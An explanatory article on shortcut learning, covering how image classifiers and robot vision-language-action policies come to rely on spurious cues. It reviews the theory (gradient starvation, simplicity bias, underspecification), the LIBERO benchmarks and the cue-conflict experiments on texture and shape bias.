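# Shortcut learning in vision and robotics models, and how interpretability could detect it

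## What a shortcut is, and how vision and robot models are trained

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task using something that merely accompanies the right answer in their training data. It affects image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, and robot policies, which map a robot's observations, often together with a written instruction, to actions. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well while its test data resemble its training data, then fail when the accompanying detail changes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses an example to introduce experiments that overwrote a policy's internal activations. A policy for a robot arm puts a can of soup into a basket on command, as people had demonstrated. When the basket moves five centimetres to the left, the policy drops the soup onto the floor.

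The instruction is the same in both cases, but the basket has moved from where it stood during training. In the demonstrations, going to the basket and going to that spot required practically the same movement, so we can't tell from success under those conditions which one the policy had learned.

### Cues, shortcuts and memorisation

A cue is any property of the input that a model could use, such as the texture of an animal's coat, the background behind it, the camera's viewpoint, or the position of an object on a table. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a task-irrelevant cue and the right output. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow", even though the person labeling the photograph would have written the same word if the cow had stood on a beach. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a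 cue, which predicts the right output in training but does not cause it. A spurious correlation in the data does not always lead the model to learn a shortcut, since a classifier may learn to identify cows by the animal itself even if every cow in its training data stands in a meadow.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which did much to popularize the term, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use shape, use location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned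 to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once location no longer predicted shape.

Some rules that fit the training data fail on new data from the same source, which is called overfitting. Shortcuts and the intended solution both work on that new data, but only the intended solution keeps working under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. A test set from the same source as the training set, however large, therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

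Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer, since nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the proper answer. Their definition also identifies a shortcut by its consequences, whereas the causal definition identifies it by what the rule relies on. The two definitions mostly pick out the same cases, but texture is a difficult one. Wrinkled grey skin is arguably part of what makes an elephant an elephant, yet a classifier that relies on skin alone will label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and Geirhos and colleagues count this as a shortcut.

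Memorisation differs from shortcut learning in that the model reproduces an answer or movement stored from particular training examples instead of computing it from the current input. Testing on new data usually reveals memorisation, but stored answers can still pass if the test examples nearly duplicate the training examples. A robot policy can combine memorisation with a shortcut by using the general look of a scene as the cue for a stored movement.

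The classic precedent for shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and tapped out the answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s, and a commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which was his signal to stop. Critics have objected that Pfungst never used false body language to make Hans give a chosen wrong answer. Removing a cue shows that performance depended on it, but planting a false cue and predicting the error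 is the stricter test.

### Telling a shortcut from incapacity

A drop in performance after a change does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the model may simply lack the skill that the new situation requires. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced an open-source robot policy of that name, includes an ambiguous example. The researchers rebuilt a toy kitchen sink from the training data, with unavoidable differences in camera placement, lighting, background and objects. In every training demonstration at that sink, the gripper had started directly above the target. Octo, an older policy, put an eggplant into a pot in five of ten trials from such a start, but in only one of ten when the gripper started from a fixed place above the sink and had to reach across. OpenVLA succeeded in all ten trials from both starts. Octo may have learned to reach down from wherever it was, or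 it may just have been bad at long reaches. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and ten trials per condition is a small sample. The same caution applies to *Embodied Interpretability*, a 2026 conference paper that starts from the premise that failures under distribution shift suggest reliance on spurious visual correlations. Such failures do suggest this, but a lack of skill can also cause them.

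A model that relies on a shortcut makes errors that anyone who knows the cue can predict, whereas an incapable model's errors have no such pattern. For example, the location-based network will call a star a moon whenever the star is in a corner where moons appeared during training. The overall score can hide this pattern completely. When locations are shuffled, the star and moon network scores no better than a coin toss, even though the shape's location determines each of its answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction", rather than a failure to learn. For robots, Grant and colleagues make a related distinction between an arm that goes confidently to the wrong place and one that never commits to a movement.

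One way to test whether a model has learned a generalisable concept, such as "the basket", is to check that its response follows the task-relevant factor when everything else changes. If the basket moves, the arm should go to its new place. If the tablecloth, lighting or neighbouring objects change, the arm should still go to the basket. Neither check is enough alone. For example, a policy that replays one stored movement will pass the tablecloth test without responding to the basket at all. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports movements that stayed nearly identical even when the target object was removed.

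*OpenVLA* includes a fairer test of whether the instruction matters. From the same five starting scenes, the researchers told each policy to lift the cheese in one set of trials and the red chili pepper in the other. OpenVLA scored 10 out of 10 and Octo scored 2.5, with half a point given for moving towards the right object. So at least one policy of this family follows a named object in some scenes. A result like this holds for the range of changes the researchers tried, and a claim that a policy has learned a general concept should state that range.

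### How image classifiers and robot policies learn

In supervised image classification, the training set consists of images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with a correct label $y_i$. A network $f$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ turns an image into a score for every possible label. Training looks for weights that make the average error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

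Here the loss $\ell$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on a handful of images, shifts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The formula contains images and labels but no information about which part of an image justifies the label. Developers then usually test the network on a random portion of the data that they held back, which will normally contain any spurious correlation present in the training portion.

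Imitation learning applies the same idea to movement. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records what the robot sensed and what it did, and the policy learns to copy the recordings. In the version that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use, known as behavioural cloning, the objective for a single task is

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

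where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ everything the robot has sensed up to moment $t$, $T$ the task, and $a_t$ the action the demonstrator took. The loss measures agreement with the demonstrator and not whether the soup ends up in the basket. There is a further difference from classification. A classifier's mistake ends with the image, whereas a policy's action determines what the camera sees next, so a small error can carry the arm into positions that no demonstration covers. One run from the starting scene to success or the step limit is a rollout.

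Much of the recent work on robot policies concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks trained on images and text and then adapted to output robot actions. Google introduced the term with its model RT-2 in July 2023. As the newsletter Understanding AI recounts, RT-2 received a camera image and a prompt, then output a short string of numbers that specified where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. It then received a new image and repeated the process. Human operators produced its robot data by steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 task attempts over 17 months.

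A VLA has two or three main parts. The vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The language backbone, a large transformer network of the kind behind chatbots, processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction. In some VLAs the backbone's output goes almost directly to the motors. The original OpenVLA produces seven numbers per time step, three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper, each from a menu of 256 values. Others have an action expert, a separate part of the network that generates the movement while drawing on the backbone. Many action experts work by flow matching: they start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a short sequence of actions, or chunk. Grant and colleagues describe the anatomy of four VLAs that recur in the research on shortcuts:

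| VLA | Parameters | Vision-language backbone | What generates the movement | Actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Llama 2 with two vision encoders | Small output network, no separate expert | 8 |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | PaliGemma | 18-layer action expert | 50 |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | SmolVLM2 | 32-layer action expert, half the backbone's width | 50 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | Eagle | 16-layer action expert | 16 |

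A policy with several inputs can pick up a cue from any of them. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, the OpenVLA-OFT paper, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) noticed that policies on a two-armed robot with extra wrist cameras sometimes ignored the instruction. They attributed this to spurious correlations in the images, which they think become more common with more viewpoints, and added a mechanism that feeds the instruction into the vision encoder.

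Each layer of a classifier or VLA produces a vector of numbers, called its activations. These are the intermediate results between the camera image and the label or movement. A researcher with access to the model can record them at every step of a rollout.

### The LIBERO benchmark

A large share of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a single robot arm handles household objects. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, that is, how well a policy picks up new tasks one after another without losing the old ones. It comprises 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

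- **Spatial:** the arm must put a bowl on a plate, and there are two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand.
- **Object:** the arm must pick up and place a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** the objects and their layout stay the same in all ten tasks, and only the goal differs.
- **Long:** the tasks take more steps and mix the demands of the other suites.

Researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained VLA on the demonstrations and then run it on the same tasks. The score is the success rate, the percentage of rollouts in which the simulator registers that the arm has reached the goal. Evaluations commonly use 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite, and *Agentic-VLA* (May 2026) still used 50 demonstrations and 50 trials per task. Scores are now close to 100%. Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average over the four suites from 76.5% to 97.1%, compared with 94.2% for π0,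 the predecessor of π0.5. They tested several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each training run and reported the best, which slightly inflates the result.

What such a score can establish depends on how far the test departs from the training. Zhou and colleagues put the relation into symbols. A task consists of an instruction $\ell$, a set of objects $\mathcal{O}$, an environment $\mathcal{E}$, a goal $G$ and a probability distribution $p_0$ over starting states. Writing the test version with a prime, they have

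$$\ell'=\ell,\quad \mathcal{O}'=\mathcal{O},\quad \mathcal{E}'=\mathcal{E},\quad G'=G,\qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_0,p_0')\le\epsilon,\quad \epsilon\ll 1$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of starting states. The test repeats the training tasks but shifts the objects' starting positions by amounts that Zhou and colleagues call almost invisible to the human eye.

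In an example scene file from Liu and colleagues, the task is to open a drawer and put a bowl in it. The bowl starts somewhere within a square about five centimetres wide, the cabinet starts within one about two centimetres wide, and their starting angles never change. Moving the bowl five centimetres from the middle of its square would put it outside the range of positions in the demonstrations. Within the square, a policy that locates the bowl and one that repeats an average of the demonstrated movements may well earn similar scores, and the scores of several leading VLAs collapse once the objects move further.

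## Why training favours shortcuts: the theory

Several things can lead training to produce a policy that repeats an average movement instead of locating the bowl. The data often contain spurious correlations, and the loss may hardly rise when a policy ignores its instruction. Neither forces a model to learn a shortcut, so theorists have also studied gradient descent, the repeated small weight changes by which networks learn. They found that it leads networks to learn some cues sooner than others, though their proofs mostly concern networks much simpler than a VLA.

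### Data that tie cues to tasks

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides what a robot observes into relevant factors $u$, which determine the right action, and irrelevant factors $v$, which do not. The target's position and the instruction are relevant, while the camera's viewpoint and the background are irrelevant. Large robot datasets combine data from many laboratories, and each laboratory usually has its own room, cameras and tasks. Suppose one laboratory films from the left while its robot stacks cups, and another films from the right while its robot opens drawers. Viewpoint then predicts the task in the combined data, even though the two are unrelated within each laboratory's data.

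Xing and colleagues measure this link in bits. The entropy $H(u)$ is the average uncertainty about $u$, which is one bit for two equally likely values and three bits for eight. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the amount by which learning $v$ reduces that uncertainty. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised score, which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other:

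$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Now take two equally large sub-datasets that have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common. Any value of $u$ then reveals which set it came from. The uncertainty about $u$ is therefore one bit for the choice of set, plus the average uncertainty that remains within a set, and the same holds for $v$:

$$H(u)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big],\qquad H(v)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big]$$

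Learning $v$ also settles which set the observation belongs to, which is worth one bit. It gives no further information about $u$, because the factors are independent within each set. So $I(u,v)=1$, and if $C$ is the sum of the four within-set entropies,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2}{2+\tfrac12 C}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

| Equally common tasks and viewpoints in each set | $C$ (bits) | Normalised score | What a viewpoint reveals about the task |
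|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 | Narrows 2 tasks to 1 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 0.5 | Narrows 4 tasks to 2 |
| 8 of each | 12 | 0.25 | Narrows 16 tasks to 8 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that more diversity within each set weakens the spurious correlation. The last column suggests a more limited reading, because the mutual information stays at one bit and only the entropies in the denominator grow. The viewpoint still rules out half of the tasks, however varied the sets become. More diversity increases the uncertainty about the task that remains once the viewpoint is known, so a policy must learn more from other inputs.

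Overlap between the sets reduces the mutual information itself. If both laboratories in the first row of the table devoted half of their demonstrations to the same third task, that task would give no information about the viewpoint. The mutual information would fall to half a bit and the normalised score to 0.4. Sharing one factor completely removes the link. For example, if both laboratories film from the same viewpoints equally often, viewpoint and task are independent in the pooled data even if the laboratories have no task in common.

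For the general case Xing and colleagues give an upper bound,

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-S}{C+4-S}$$

where $S$ adds up, over both sets and both factors, the fraction of the data whose values occur in both sets. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (all values shared). The bound holds if the shared values are equally common in both sets, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose there are two viewpoints and two tasks, and one laboratory uses the first of each 90% of the time while the other uses them 10% of the time. Every value occurs in both sets, so the bound is zero, but the true score is 0.32. The proof wrongly carries the independence within each set over to the pooled data. A few shared demonstrations therefore do less than the formula promises, and laboratories would need to match how often they use each viewpoint as well as which ones they use.

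The assumption that the sets are separate is realistic for instructions. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks across 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, and only 165 of those tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. The assumption of independence within a set is more doubtful. In one Berkeley sub-dataset, people moved around in the background during recording, so the background changed along with the task.

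### Ignoring the instruction can cost almost nothing

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, a paper on pretraining the action expert of a VLA, ask what a policy loses by never using its instruction. They take the argument from earlier work on a policy called BayesVLA. Write $o$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated action, the lowest average loss any policy can reach is the conditional entropy $H(a\mid o,\ell)$, the uncertainty about the action that remains given the image and the instruction. For a policy that uses only the image, the lowest loss is $H(a\mid o)$. The gap between them is the information that the instruction adds about the action, and this quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the information that the action adds about the instruction:

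$$H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,\ell)=H(\ell\mid o)-H(\ell\mid o,a)\le H(\ell\mid o)\le\varepsilon$$

The first inequality holds because entropy cannot be negative. If the scene almost determines the instruction, so that $H(\ell\mid o)$ is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, the best vision-only policy does at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy that uses both the scene and the instruction.

For example, suppose two instructions are equally likely in 10% of scenes and only one ever occurs in each of the others. The uncertainty is one bit in the ambiguous scenes and zero elsewhere, so $\varepsilon=0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1$ bit. A vision-only policy that guesses in the ambiguous scenes will do the wrong task in 5% of all scenes. In a test where every scene allows two instructions, the same policy will do the wrong task half the time.

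Xu and colleagues attribute the small $\varepsilon$ in robot data to the imbalance between the hundreds of images in a recording and its single instruction. How well the images identify the instruction matters more than how many there are. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same layout, so the first image leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. Once the arm is moving towards the drawer, though, the image is enough to identify the task. If the ambiguity lasted for the first tenth of each recording and then vanished, the average uncertainty would be only 0.33 bits. A loss averaged over all images therefore gives little weight to the opening movement, when the policy most needs the instruction.

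The bound describes the best achievable loss but does not determine which policy training will find. Xu and colleagues assert, without deriving it, that gradient descent tends to favour the vision-only policy because it is simpler. Also, many action experts minimise a squared error, as in flow matching, instead of a log-probability loss, so a figure in bits applies to them only roughly.

A larger difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ depends only on the data, whereas Xu and colleagues found large differences between training procedures. On a simulated pick-and-place test with unseen objects, their network succeeded in 56% of trials after ordinary joint training and in 84% when they first trained the action expert on images and actions without instructions. Both versions learned their actions from robot data only. The bound does not explain the improvement, because the first stage deliberately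 produces a vision-only policy, after which using the instruction can lower the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. The same limit applies in ordinary training, so the explanation has to involve the path that training takes.

### Strong cues come first

A model with two weights is enough to show how the path training takes matters. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the model's score be $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The first cue, shape, always equals the label ($x_1=y$). The second cue, background, is three times as strong but less reliable, with $x_2=3y$ in 90% of the pictures and $x_2=-3y$ in the other 10%. Both weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$ adds 0.1 times the average of $(y-f)\,x_i$ to each weight $w_i$.

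At the first step this average is 1 for shape and $0.9\times3-0.1\times3=2.4$ for background, so the weights become 0.1 and 0.24. In a typical positive picture, shape now adds 0.1 to the score and background adds 0.72. In an exceptional one the score is $0.1-0.72=-0.62$, and the model gets it wrong. After one step the model is 90% accurate and follows the background whenever the two cues disagree. It first classifies the exceptions correctly at step 16, and with further training the weights approach 1 and 0. The model learned the less reliable cue first because that cue was stronger, and later stopped relying on it.

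If the background always matches the label, that correction never happens. The first step produces weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for background, which give a positive picture a score of $0.1+0.9=1$. The error is then zero, so learning stops. Shape supplies only a tenth of this score, so a positive picture with the opposite background scores $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The model will misclassify every picture with the opposite background, even though it could have classified them all correctly from shape alone.

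Xing and colleagues make a similar argument about robot data. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first change to each factor's weight is proportional to the factor's covariance with the target, so a factor with more widely spread values gets a larger change. They found that the sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, and suggest that this is why policies rely on visual cues more than on the text. The comparison is suggestive at most, because they measured images and instructions with different pretrained encoders, whose distances may not be on the same scale.

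### Gradient starvation

When one cue reduces the error so far that training hardly learns the others, theorists speak of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent cues that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two labels this loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and an example's influence on the next weight change is proportional to

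$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

An example with a score of zero has an influence of 0.5. Once a strong cue has brought $yf$ to 5, the influence falls to 0.0067, about 1/75 of that. Any other cue in the same example then has almost no effect on the weights, however well it predicts the label.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as follows. One cue starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The two-cue model with a fully reliable background behaves this way. If the background is $k$ times as strong as shape, shape supplies $1/(1+k^2)$ of the score, which is half when the cues are equally strong and a tenth when $k=3$. They prove the effect for two weakly coupled directions in a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, a network behaves like a linear model built on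 a fixed set of functions, which makes the mathematics tractable.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a line could separate the classes by a narrow gap, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation methods did not change this. They point out that gradient starvation can also help. If the dominant cue remains valid in use, a model that ignores the weaker ones has fewer ways to overfit.

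Starvation explains less when the strong cue has exceptions. An exception the model gets badly wrong, with $yf=-5$, has an influence of 0.993, about 148 times that of a picture it gets right by the same amount. A few exceptions should therefore be enough for the model to learn the reliable cue, as they were in the two-weight model, but larger networks do not always behave this way.

### Simplicity bias

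In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) make precise the idea that networks learn simple rules. The fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as a cue allows, the simpler the cue. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

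Shah and colleagues prove that when a network with one hidden layer trains on a one-piece cue and a three-band cue, both perfectly predictive, it puts nearly all the weight on the one-piece cue and leaves the weights on the three-band cue close to their random starting values. In experiments with larger networks, shuffling the simple cue between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the banded cues together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the networks learned the banded ones perfectly. Four standard image networks trained on pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck also relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

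In another test, the simple cue predicted the label for only 95% of examples, while each banded cue predicted it for all of them. Six networks still relied on the simple cue and scored between 94% and 95% on new data. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions without learning a reliable cue. They seem to have memorised these exceptions, which would explain why the exceptions did not push training towards the reliable cues. The two-weight model has no spare capacity to memorise exceptions, so it had to learn shape.

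This account is harder to apply to photographs, because nobody can count the straight pieces that a background or a texture requires. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious cues are simple. Without a measure of simplicity that is independent of the model, researchers risk calling a cue simple because the model learned it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work lacked a general definition of simplicity and therefore used partly artificial datasets. They define it rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

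*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups in the data even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the model to learn than another. Balancing a dataset removes a correlation but does not make the cues equally easy to learn.

### Predictivity against availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with two cues and varied each property independently, for example by multiplying a cue by a larger number to make it more available. A less predictive cue may still carry some useful information, so even a statistically optimal classifier would give it some weight.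 They therefore counted only a model's reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier as shortcut bias.

When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when the more available cue was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. An 18-layer image network (ResNet-18) showed the same bias in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, relying too much on the larger shape. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason classifiers rely on them.

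Their theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the strength of a cue and $\mu_i$ a number that rises with its predictivity. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the bias favours the stronger cue 1 over cue 2 whenever

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2$$

For cues that are 85% and 90% predictive, $\mu$ is about 1.04 and 1.28. By this formula, the less predictive cue would need to be only about 1.24 times as strong as the other for the model to favour it. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it assumes that examples of the same class hardly differ. Cues that are wrong 10% or 15% of the time don't fit that assumption well, so 1.24 is an illustration at best.

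Hermann and colleagues prove that availability produces no bias in linear networks, and they found little bias in their experiments with linear models. This is consistent with the two-weight model, where the strong background supplied nine-tenths of the score, because their theorem compares outputs over the training distribution. Two perfectly linked cues never conflict there, whereas the two-weight model failed on pictures where they did. When the background was an imperfect cue and training ran long enough, that model ended up using shape alone, as an optimal classifier would.

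### The dispute over linear networks and margins

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute the idea that linear networks escape. They consider training examples that form clusters, most of which contain the spurious cue. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

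where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ the distance of its centre from zero, and $V$ the average variance within clusters. With no variance the share cancels out, and a cluster with 45% of the data gets the same weight as one with 5% at the same distance. Setting the distance to 1 and $V$ to 0.5 gives weights of 0.47 and 0.09. In real data the points in a cluster do scatter, so the majority has more influence on the result.

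The disagreement is partly about what counts as shortcut bias. Lim and colleagues derive the best linear fit to the training data, whereas Hermann and colleagues measure how far a model departs from an optimal classifier for those data. A model that follows the majority because that is the best policy in training has no shortcut bias in Hermann's sense, but it will still fail when the majority changes, which is what matters to users.

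Lim and colleagues also challenge an explanation based on margins, the distances between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on a strong but imperfect shortcut and a weaker cue that was always right. The model used the shortcut where it worked and overfitted the remaining examples, so it did worse than chance once the correlation changed. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck. Puli and colleagues attribute the result to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as scores grow and so drives a linear model towards the widest possible margin, and a strong cue produces more margin for the same size of weight.

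One proposed remedy is spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores. Pezeshki and colleagues introduced it to counter gradient starvation. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, a linear model approaches the same balance of weights as one trained with squared error. That balance also favours the majority clusters, so maximising margins cannot be the only cause of this bias.

The results of Shah and colleagues also complicate the margin account. Their networks learned a boundary from the simple cue, although one that used all the cues would have had a much wider margin. This result is compatible with the margin account, because the quantity that training maximises in a nonlinear network need not be the distance between its boundary and the data. But it means an explanation that works for linear models may not extend to deep ones.

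Lim and colleagues tried to extend their analysis to a pretrained ResNet-18. On photographs of birds and of faces, the labels that the network had in effect learned scored higher on their measure of availability than the true labels did. This supports the theory, but they found the learned labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so it does not show that the measure could have identified the shortcut in advance. They report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. Another limitation is that it tracks how fast a model learns a cue, which is an imperfect guide to how much the cue influences the trained model.

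### Many solutions with the same score

These accounts of gradient descent all suggest that repeated training runs on the same data should favour the same cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) focuses instead on how much can vary. It calls a training pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified if it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, although they can behave differently in use. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behaviour can differ between training runs even after developers have dealt with known problems such as poorly curated data.

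The two-weight model with a fully reliable background is underspecified in this sense, because every pair of weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$ fits the data perfectly. Training from zero led to weights of 0.1 and 0.3. If the weights start at 0.6 and $-0.2$ instead, the initial score is still zero for every picture, and the first step takes them to 0.7 and 0.1. This model also fits the data perfectly, but on a picture with the opposite background its score is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, which is correct. The data, loss and training procedure are the same in both runs, so whether the model fails when the background changes depends only on the starting weights.

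Pretraining largely sets a VLA's starting weights. This may explain why pretraining the action expert helped Xu and colleagues so much when their bound gave no reason to expect it, although nobody has proved this for networks of that size. Underspecification does not predict which cue a given model will use. Simplicity and availability do, but the evidence for them comes mainly from data in which researchers built the competing cues themselves.

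## Experiments on image models

In most photographs, shape, texture, colour and background all match the same label, so researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which of them a model used. They have therefore altered images so that the cues match different labels, or removed one of the cues. They have also built training sets in which a chosen cue usually appeared with the label, then tested models on images where it did not.

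### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known altered images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan a picture with small filters, and ImageNet contains more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers took 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks they tested classified correctly. A style-transfer program then gave each object the texture of something else, producing 1,280 cue-conflict images. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, gave the original photograph of a cat a 71% probability of being a tabby. When the same cat had the texture of elephant skin, the network's top answer was Indian elephant, at 64%.

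People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. For example, if a network sees 100 images of cats with elephant skin and answers "cat" for 20, "elephant" for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks.

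Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. The researchers gave this result less weight because the training data had no such pictures, so the networks might have been unable to process them. The cue-conflict images look fairly natural, and when the networks misclassify them, they usually choose the category that matches the texture.

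To test whether the preference for texture came from the data, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to favour shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 10% of the repainted ones.

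The evidence is mixed for the claim in the paper's subtitle that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The network trained on repainted pictures was more robust than the standard network to nearly every distortion except blur, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard network. The version that slightly beat the standard network was trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, then again on the ordinary ones alone. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists this version's shape bias as 20.5%, marginally below the standard network's 21.4%, so a stronger preference for shape can't explain why it did better.

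### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the main claim. They object that style transfer carried over colour and bits of outline along with the texture, and that it strengthened the texture cue by spreading it over the background as well as the object. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

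Their own experiment removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what the same viewer or network scored on the unaltered pictures. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

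| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
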